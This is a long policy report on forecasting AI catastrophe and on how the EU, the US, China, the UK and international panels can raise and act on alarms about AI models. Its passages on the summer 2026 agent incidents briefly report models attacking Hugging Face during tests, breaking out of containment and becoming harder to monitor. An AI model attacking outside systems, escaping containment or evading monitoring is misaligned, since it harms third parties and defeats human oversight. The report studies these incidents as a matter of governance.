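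In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, €1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. This works less well for distant events, because traders must wait years to be paid, and for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 10% chance of paying €1 in 20 years would be worth only 4.6 cents today (10 cents / 1.04^20).

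The website Metaculus combines forecasts without trading. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) describes a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% on 28 January, before jumping to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Two days before that jump, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". A warning of 13 days would be useful to a hospital or a power company, but Hickman worked for Metaculus and chose a case in which its forecast did well, so the example cannot show how often such forecasts are right.

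### How the 2022 tournament turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 questions that had answers by 2025 and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
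|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models improved all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in another technology, carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

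Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. A government that pays for expert forecasts should therefore compare them with a trend line, which costs almost nothing to produce.

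### Scenario exercises

A scenario exercise explores what could happen without predicting that it will. Participants choose a starting event, list the developments whose outcomes are uncertain, and turn them into a few different stories. They then play the people who would have to respond in each story, and record what they could not find out or had no authority to do.

Officials in the invented city could rehearse the morning of the faulty update. They might discover within an hour that nobody knows who can order the developer to withdraw it. That discovery would be useful whether the chance of a faulty update is 0.1% or 10%.

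Readers can easily mistake a detailed scenario for a forecast, especially if it includes dates. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI progresses very rapidly. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2025 the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic pushed back their own estimates of when AGI would arrive, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

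The same group makes its forecasts separately, with a mathematical model. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate the computing power needed to build an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and a better model. New data can show that such a forecast is wrong, but a scenario can be a good exercise even if none of it comes true.

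### Canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone use "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, to mean milestones in AI research that would signal much more progress to come. To find them, organisers choose an event that worries them and ask experts what AI would need to be able to do first. The experts then draw a causal map, with an arrow from each milestone to those it makes possible. The canaries are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that must be passed to reach later milestones.

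Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of AI being used to manipulate voters. The organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. The campaigners might answer that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in machine learning, linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the language skills that a convincing bot needs. Sentiment analysis, or recognising the feelings expressed in a text, might be a canary (an early warning sign).

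The second illustration draws on interviews with 25 experts about what prevented AI from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. It produced three candidate warning signs: representing ideas as separate parts that can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and reasoning about things that cannot be observed directly. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the underlying map themselves and call it far from definitive.

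A canary, or early-warning milestone, is useful only if it leaves enough time to act before the harm, and one breakthrough might lead to the next very quickly. Errors in the map of how milestones are connected could direct attention to the wrong research, and even an accurate map could help developers by showing them what to work on. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor some false canaries than miss a real one. They proposed the method without a full trial, so it has no record of successes and failures.

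The method could be more useful for dependence on AI, which grows through visible decisions. A map for the invented city might include the first hospital to let AI sort patients without a nurse checking the results, or the first power company to retire its old forecasting method. Officials could observe either event without testing a model.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI can now forecast many short-term events about as well as skilled people. Metaculus runs contests in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and it compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals.

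| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus published the spring result in September 2026 (Wilson, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and the summer result in December (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. This does not prove that the teams are equally skilled, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

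Other contests had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete with them. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems took the first two places when it ended in September.

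These contests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters when those claims rest on questions already resolved, because information about the answers can leak into the test. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI.

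Bots would help governments mainly by covering more questions. A ministry could have them update thousands of forecasts every morning, which it cannot ask of ten professionals. The forecasts might cover whether a given supplier will have a long outage this month, or whether a freely downloadable model will pass a certain hacking test by March. Staff could then investigate any forecast that changed sharply. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows how a government might present the results. It places forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasons.

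Adding more bots does not necessarily improve warnings. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. Bots built on similar models may also share blind spots. And if three vendors in the invented city rent the same model and none has disclosed it, no bot can work that out from public information.

### Why short-term skill does not carry over to catastrophes

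Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

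The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risk, so that accuracy gives little basis for deciding which side to trust.

Even a longer record of forecasts would not help much, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, the estimate is 10,000 times too high, but the Brier penalty is only 0.0001 when the event does not happen. Saying 60% instead of 70% about an ordinary event that does happen adds 0.07 to the penalty, which is 700 times as much. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every rare danger and still rank near the top of a tournament.

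Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the same point with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability, but one reports it exactly and the other never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens gives almost no feedback on forecasts of it. If one forecaster puts the chance at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, ten years without a catastrophe favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 (0.9999^10 / 0.99^10). Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 300 such years, during which AI would have changed radically.

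Forecasters also disagree about what would count as the event they are forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave this a combined 96% chance, but the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition made it nearly useless for policy. "Catastrophe" is at least as hard to define, particularly if the harm is an ongoing condition with no clear start.

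### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. Forecasters can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles losing control of a superhuman AI. They can also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

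Some critics of probability estimates for AI catastrophe also question whether they are a legitimate basis for policy. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that an expert's hunch does not provide one. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

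Hickman replies that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making a forecast. Calling a risk "negligible" implies a low probability but leaves readers to guess how low. Explicit numbers let people see where they disagree, say in advance what would change their minds, and build a track record on related short-term questions.

The finance ministry's choice about the invented city shows how a decision can imply a probability. The backup system costs €4 million a year and halves the chance of a €500 million failure, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance is above

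4 / (0.5 × 500) = 1.6%

Hickman is right that a ministry that decides on cost alone and refuses the backup is acting as if the chance were below 1.6%, even if nobody writes the number down. But the calculation gives only the probability at which the decision changes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism still applies to anyone who claims to know whether the real probability is higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against relying on forecasts is most convincing for human extinction, and weaker for the failures of connected systems that most concern the invented city. Cloud outages, faulty updates and blackouts are imperfect comparisons, but they have happened many times. An estimate based on them could reasonably help a ministry decide whether to buy a backup. It would be a poor basis for halting AI development, which would cost far more and so needs much stronger evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor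 believe that restricting AI would increase the danger, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident of that.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the research centre CSET proposes giving policymakers more than one number. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side in six has a star, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four in six could have one, since two are blank, and Lohn calls this Plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, based on the sides seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much is unknown.

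Two experts can both give a 25% chance of catastrophe while having very different amounts of evidence. One might have strong evidence, with 25% of the weight for a catastrophe, 75% against and nothing unknown. The other might have almost none, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. Both can arrive at 25% because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same. A minister who saw all three figures from each expert would know that the second was mostly reporting ignorance, and might pay for better evidence before choosing an expensive policy.

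## Which governments can raise an alarm about AI, and with what powers?

A government can act on a worrying forecast or test result only if someone has the authority to raise an alarm and someone has the power to respond. The European Union has the most developed arrangement. It has given 60 independent experts a legal right to warn about a particular AI model, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand changes to a model and fine its developer. The US federal government relies mainly on developers' cooperation, and the UK has skilled testers with no special legal powers. China has a strong general emergency law, but it was not written for AI. International panels can inform governments but cannot compel anyone to act.

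| | Who watches | Who may raise an alarm | What the alarm sets in motion | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, with a panel of 60 experts | A majority of the panel | The AI Office must act or close the alert, normally within two weeks | None in the Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings |
| US federal government | Security agencies and CAISI, if developers agree | The director of the National Security Agency can designate a model | Voluntary early access for the government | The tests are classified |
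| China | Governments at every level | County governments and above | Emergency measures that grow with the level of warning | Routine for natural hazards |
| UK | AISI | AISI, by telling ministers, developers or the public | No legal duty for anybody | Regular published test results |
| International | Expert panels | The same panels, in their reports | No legal duty for anybody | Published reports |

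### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's experts sit on the AI Act's Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment to two-year terms on 1 June 2026. The Commission says most of them work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, as chair. No member may work for an AI developer during their term.

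The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, such as high-impact capabilities. The alert must describe the facts, explain the panel's reasons and identify a contact at the developer.

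"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, but the panel also has to vote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. If the early signs of a real danger were ambiguous, each expert might independently have a 40% chance of finding them convincing. On average, 24 would then support an alert, and the chance of reaching 31 votes would be only about 4%. If 20 votes were enough, the chance of an alert would be 88%.

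The majority rule protects developers from alarms that most experts consider groundless, but the panel may miss dangers that only a minority recognises at first. Experts talk to each other, so a persuasive minority could win over the rest. The panel may also adopt a "silence procedure", which would make an alert much easier to issue by counting members who do not object as agreeing.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if twenty members, a third of the panel, vote to do so. Only a member already appointed to lead one of the panel's tasks can make the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. The panel therefore depends on the AI Office for much of its evidence as well as for action on its alerts. The regulation provides fees only for work the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative apparently do it unpaid.

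Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when it receives the answer. It must also inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measures. The AI Office could use most of the same powers without an alert, so in practice an alert mainly forces it to decide.

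Suppose members of the panel suspect that a popular model has a hidden flaw but need the developer's records to be sure. The procedure could take nine weeks: two for the AI Office to process their request for information, four for the developer to reply, one for the panel to vote and two for the AI Office to decide what to do. The panel could cut this to three weeks by issuing an alert on the evidence it already had. That would still be far too slow for the faulty update in the invented city, which does its damage in a day. The procedure is better suited to dangers that build up over months, such as improving hacking abilities or growing dependence on one model.

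Dependence on AI fits the legal wording less well than hacking does. An alert concerns a risk that a model poses across the EU, and a model that usually works properly may not seem to pose one. The panel could argue that a fault in a model used by hospitals in 20 countries would be such a risk, but it would first have to find out which hospitals used the model.

The panel does not seem to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, describes the panel's briefings, its questions to developers and its plans, but mentions no alert. The public might not hear about one immediately. The regulation requires the panel to publish its opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal business secrets or damage the EU's strategic interests. It does not say whether an alert counts as an opinion or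 a recommendation.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to models to test them, and require developers to correct problems or reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

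Withdrawing a model could cause the failure that the alarm was meant to prevent. If the Commission ordered the developer in the invented city to take its model offline, the hospital, the bank and the power company would all lose it at once, just as they would in an outage. A regulator can't safely use this power, its strongest, until it knows who depends on the model and how long they can manage without it.

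People outside the panel can alert the AI Office too. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office opened a complaint tool for individuals and businesses, a secure channel for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build products on another company's model. The three vendors in the invented city could use the last channel. But all three channels are for suspected breaches of the Act, and a faulty update is not necessarily a breach. The two-week deadline that applies to an alert from the panel does not apply to any of them.

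The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

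### The first test of those powers

The agent incidents of summer 2026 happened just before the AI Office's powers began. EU officials said OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about them privately before the public found out, according to a news report carried by Euronext. The officials did not say whether these were formal reports under the Act. The disclosures show that developers will sometimes tell a regulator about a problem early, although in OpenAI's case Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

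By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the Act's new powers, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported, and the Commission would not discuss its conversations with the companies about the incidents.

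More specific questions followed in the autumn. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission says the questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

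The panel therefore influenced an inquiry without issuing an alert. It may have most of its influence this way, since it can contribute questions without a vote of 31 members. However, this works only while the AI Office wants the panel's help. An alert would matter more if the AI Office were reluctant to act.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and had opened no formal investigation, though one could begin in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By then 138 days had passed since OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. At the growth rate that AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete would almost double in that time (2^(4.5/4.7) ≈ 1.9). Careful legal work takes months, and a court might overturn a hasty fine.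 But an investigation is mainly meant to establish what went wrong and who is responsible, so it cannot replace a quick warning to other companies that their tests may have the same weakness.

The Commission may also lack jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents attacked outside companies during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. A good practical reason to prefer this interpretation is that if the exemption covered everything before a model's release, the AI Office could do least about the newest and most capable models, even after one had harmed an outsider.

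Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November, other organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with tests and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They pointed out that the AI Office relies heavily on developers' own declarations, and asked for staff and tools to check them.

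Enforcement against American companies also has political consequences. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much this has affected its decisions about AI.

### Voluntary review in the United States

The US briefly required more of AI developers than it does now. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made some developers share information with the federal government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, NOTUS reports. The government changed course in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed intelligence and security officials. In May, several leading developers agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

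Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in these steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model it is building meets that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
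3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before the wider release.

The order is similar to what Anthropic did by itself in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected companies first. Its main advantage over Anthropic's approach is that the government can use classified knowledge of attackers and help choose which defenders get access first. Small organisations could also benefit, because a separate part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

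Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other requirement for government approval before release. A developer could decline to take part, or could offer five days of access instead of 30. If the NSA found a serious danger on the last day, the order would give it no power to delay the release.

An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a full evaluation takes two weeks, a 30-day review leaves about 16 days to warn software companies and fix what the model can attack, while a 90-day review would leave 76. Few power companies could find, test and install a major security update in 16 days.

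The secrecy is also a problem because outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible, whether any model has crossed it, or whether the government missed something. There is a case for classifying the exact tests, since publishing them could help attackers, or help developers train models to do well on them. The order also does not require agencies to publish the framework they agree on with developers. A hospital trying to judge its risk gets no information from this part of the scheme unless an agency chooses to provide it.

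The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies three possible gaps: important developers might not take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The definition already concerns only hacking, so the invented city's shared model could run half of the country's hospitals without qualifying. Foreign developers are another likely gap, since CAISI tested China's Kimi K3 only after its release.

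### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Another part of the order comes closer to what disaster agencies mean by an early-warning system. It directs the Treasury, with the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which are most urgent and help distribute fixes.

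If five companies use AI to search the same program, they may all report the same flaw, and the program's maintainers have to read five reports before fixing anything. A shared list of flaws would let them deal with it once. It would also give the warning a clear recipient and a clear action, since a power company can install a fix without judging how dangerous a particular AI model is.

Participation is voluntary here as well, and funding is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would create an attractive target for attackers. Attackers who stole a list of uncorrected flaws could exploit them before they were fixed.

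### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, among the signatories. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems, the problem in the summer's incidents.

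The accord could improve detection inside companies. OpenAI's teams had noticed parts of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a board committee that read an auditor's report might have asked why the tests were still running. But under the arrangement Rugaber and colleagues describe, the auditor's findings go to the company's board. A regulator could not compare the reports, so it might miss that several developers were using the same careless testing company.

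Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee it. A moral commitment gives those people no legal right to see a company's records, although companies may cooperate to avoid public criticism or stricter laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord does state that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

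### What the US government can do without a special law

The US government may have powers beyond the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service mentions in passing that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, but does not explain which law the administration used. If this is accurate, the US government had by July 2026 taken more drastic action on a model than the Commission has under the AI Act.

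However, a power with no published trigger or procedure is a weak basis for early warning. Developers cannot tell which test result would lead to a suspension, so they cannot prepare for it, and some may become reluctant to share worrying results. Organisations that use the model cannot tell how much notice they would get. The EU's procedure is slower, but it specifies who decides and what they must consider.

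US states have filled part of the gap with reporting laws. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives reports of serious incidents under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and was due to take effect in January 2027. State governments can learn from these reports that something has gone wrong, but neither law creates an expert body with the right to warn about a model that has not yet caused an incident.

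Congress has considered several ways to go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require testing before certain systems are released, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes security testing for frontier models. The AI Kill Switch Act covers shutting down dangerous models and reporting incidents. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Some of these ideas may therefore do better in the new Congress, but Trump could still veto them.

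### China's emergency law

China has a more general system. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. For the first three, officials use four levels of warning, from blue (least serious) to red (most serious). The law divides the handling of emergencies into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

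The law sets out in advance what governments do at each level. At the lower levels, local governments collect more information, ask experts to assess the danger and tell the public how to avoid harm. At orange or red, they also put rescue teams on standby, prepare supplies, protect essential services and, if necessary, move people or close public places. This is close to a trigger, and it includes the readiness to respond that the EU's alert lacks. A Chinese city that expected a shared AI model to fail could in principle use the same procedure as for a chemical leak.

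It is less clear who would notice that the model was about to fail. The law was designed for dangers that local officials can observe, such as a rising river, and a county government cannot see a flaw in a model that a company runs in another province. National policy has started to address this. China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI among the risks that authorities should prepare for, and in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. Neither of these instructions shows that a warning system for AI works.

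China has two other relevant powers. First, officials can prevent a release, because companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. The US executive order expressly does not allow this. The Chinese assessments have focused more on what a chatbot might say, including about politics, than on whether hospitals could manage without it. Second, since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant network incidents within an hour. This rule covers software faults as well as attacks, so it would probably apply to the power company's bad forecasts if they disrupted the supply.

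Authorities may learn of an incident quickly and still be slow to warn the public. Chinese officials can keep an incident secret if they think news of it would cause unrest, and local officials may fear punishment for reporting bad news. In December 2019, several doctors in Wuhan recognised a dangerous new illness, and the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. The doctors' warnings met resistance even though China had built a national system for reporting infectious diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. The revised emergency law forbids officials to delay, conceal or falsify reports, but this works only if officials believe they are safer reporting honestly than staying silent.

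### The UK's testers

AISI, part of the British government's science and technology department, probably knows more about dangerous abilities in frontier models than most other public bodies. The government set it up without any legal power over developers, so it tests unreleased models only when their developers agree. It can warn a developer, advise ministers or publish its results, but it cannot demand a model, delay a release or require an electricity company to prepare.

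Under this arrangement, developers may share more because the research body cannot punish them, and AISI could recruit specialists and start work without waiting for Parliament. Its published test results, such as those on Mythos Preview and Kimi K3, have been specific enough for other people to use. But early warning then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, which is most likely to weaken when the results are bad and a competitor is about to release a model.

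In 2024 the UK government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to impose them. A separate cybersecurity bill, introduced in November 2025, would let regulators supervise suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services. These might eventually include an AI vendor that many hospitals rely on.

Ministers can also make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an emergency has happened or is about to happen and existing laws are not enough. The Act's definition of an emergency includes disruption to health services, energy, money and communications, so it would cover most of the invented city's disaster. But the powers are a last resort, and ministers did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A disputed test result from AISI would be very unlikely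 to meet the standard.

### Panels that can inform but not compel

International bodies have even less power. The *International AI Safety Report* began after a summit in the UK in 2023, and around 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also a member of the EU's Scientific Panel. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members. Its job is to produce an annual summary of policy-relevant evidence without recommending policies, and it does not cover military uses.

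These reports can help governments agree on what the evidence shows, when each might otherwise rely on its own companies' claims. They also give a free expert assessment to countries that cannot afford their own AISI. But neither body can require a developer to answer questions, and an annual report is too slow to warn about a particular model, since several generations of models may appear between reports.

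Some governments want a body to monitor AI continuously. Finland and Norway have proposed an international organisation to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which cannot give orders either. That board is useful largely because its members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators that can act at home on what they learn from it.

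Most governments have no equivalent authority over AI developers. The US government, which has the most influence over the leading companies, opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. An international monitor could still tell 22 governments on the same morning that a widely used model was failing. In most of those countries, the recipients could warn hospitals and power companies, but they could only ask the developer to withdraw the update.

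## When does a warning lead to action?

Many disasters followed clear warnings that nobody acted on. A warning can fail because nobody puts the signs together, because the people in charge don't believe it, because nobody has the authority to respond, or because responding is too great a burden. It often makes sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong, as long as the burden of responding is small compared with the harm. People find this hard under pressure, so most proposed remedies involve deciding beforehand what to do.

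### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States, which had broken Japan's diplomatic code and knew that war was close. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the much larger mass of irrelevant or contradictory information. Historians can pick out the signals because they know what happened next, but in 1941 American officials were also reading signs of attacks on the Soviet Union and South-East Asia.

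Even an explicit warning did not help. On 27 November, Washington told its commanders in Hawaii to expect war, but did not mention an attack on Hawaii. The army commander there thought the main danger was sabotage, so the army parked its aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that the leaders who receive intelligence are at fault more often than the people who collect it. Leaders have little time and tend to interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. Every reform also has a drawback. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to always argue against the majority, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual.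 Better tests of AI models and more incident reports would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of each booster. The engineers feared that cold weather would make the rings too stiff to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers six months earlier that a failure could kill the crew.

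In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials attacked the evidence, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". Four managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

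The engineers were right, but they had not presented their evidence in its most convincing form. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place on both cold and warm days. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about one in 300.

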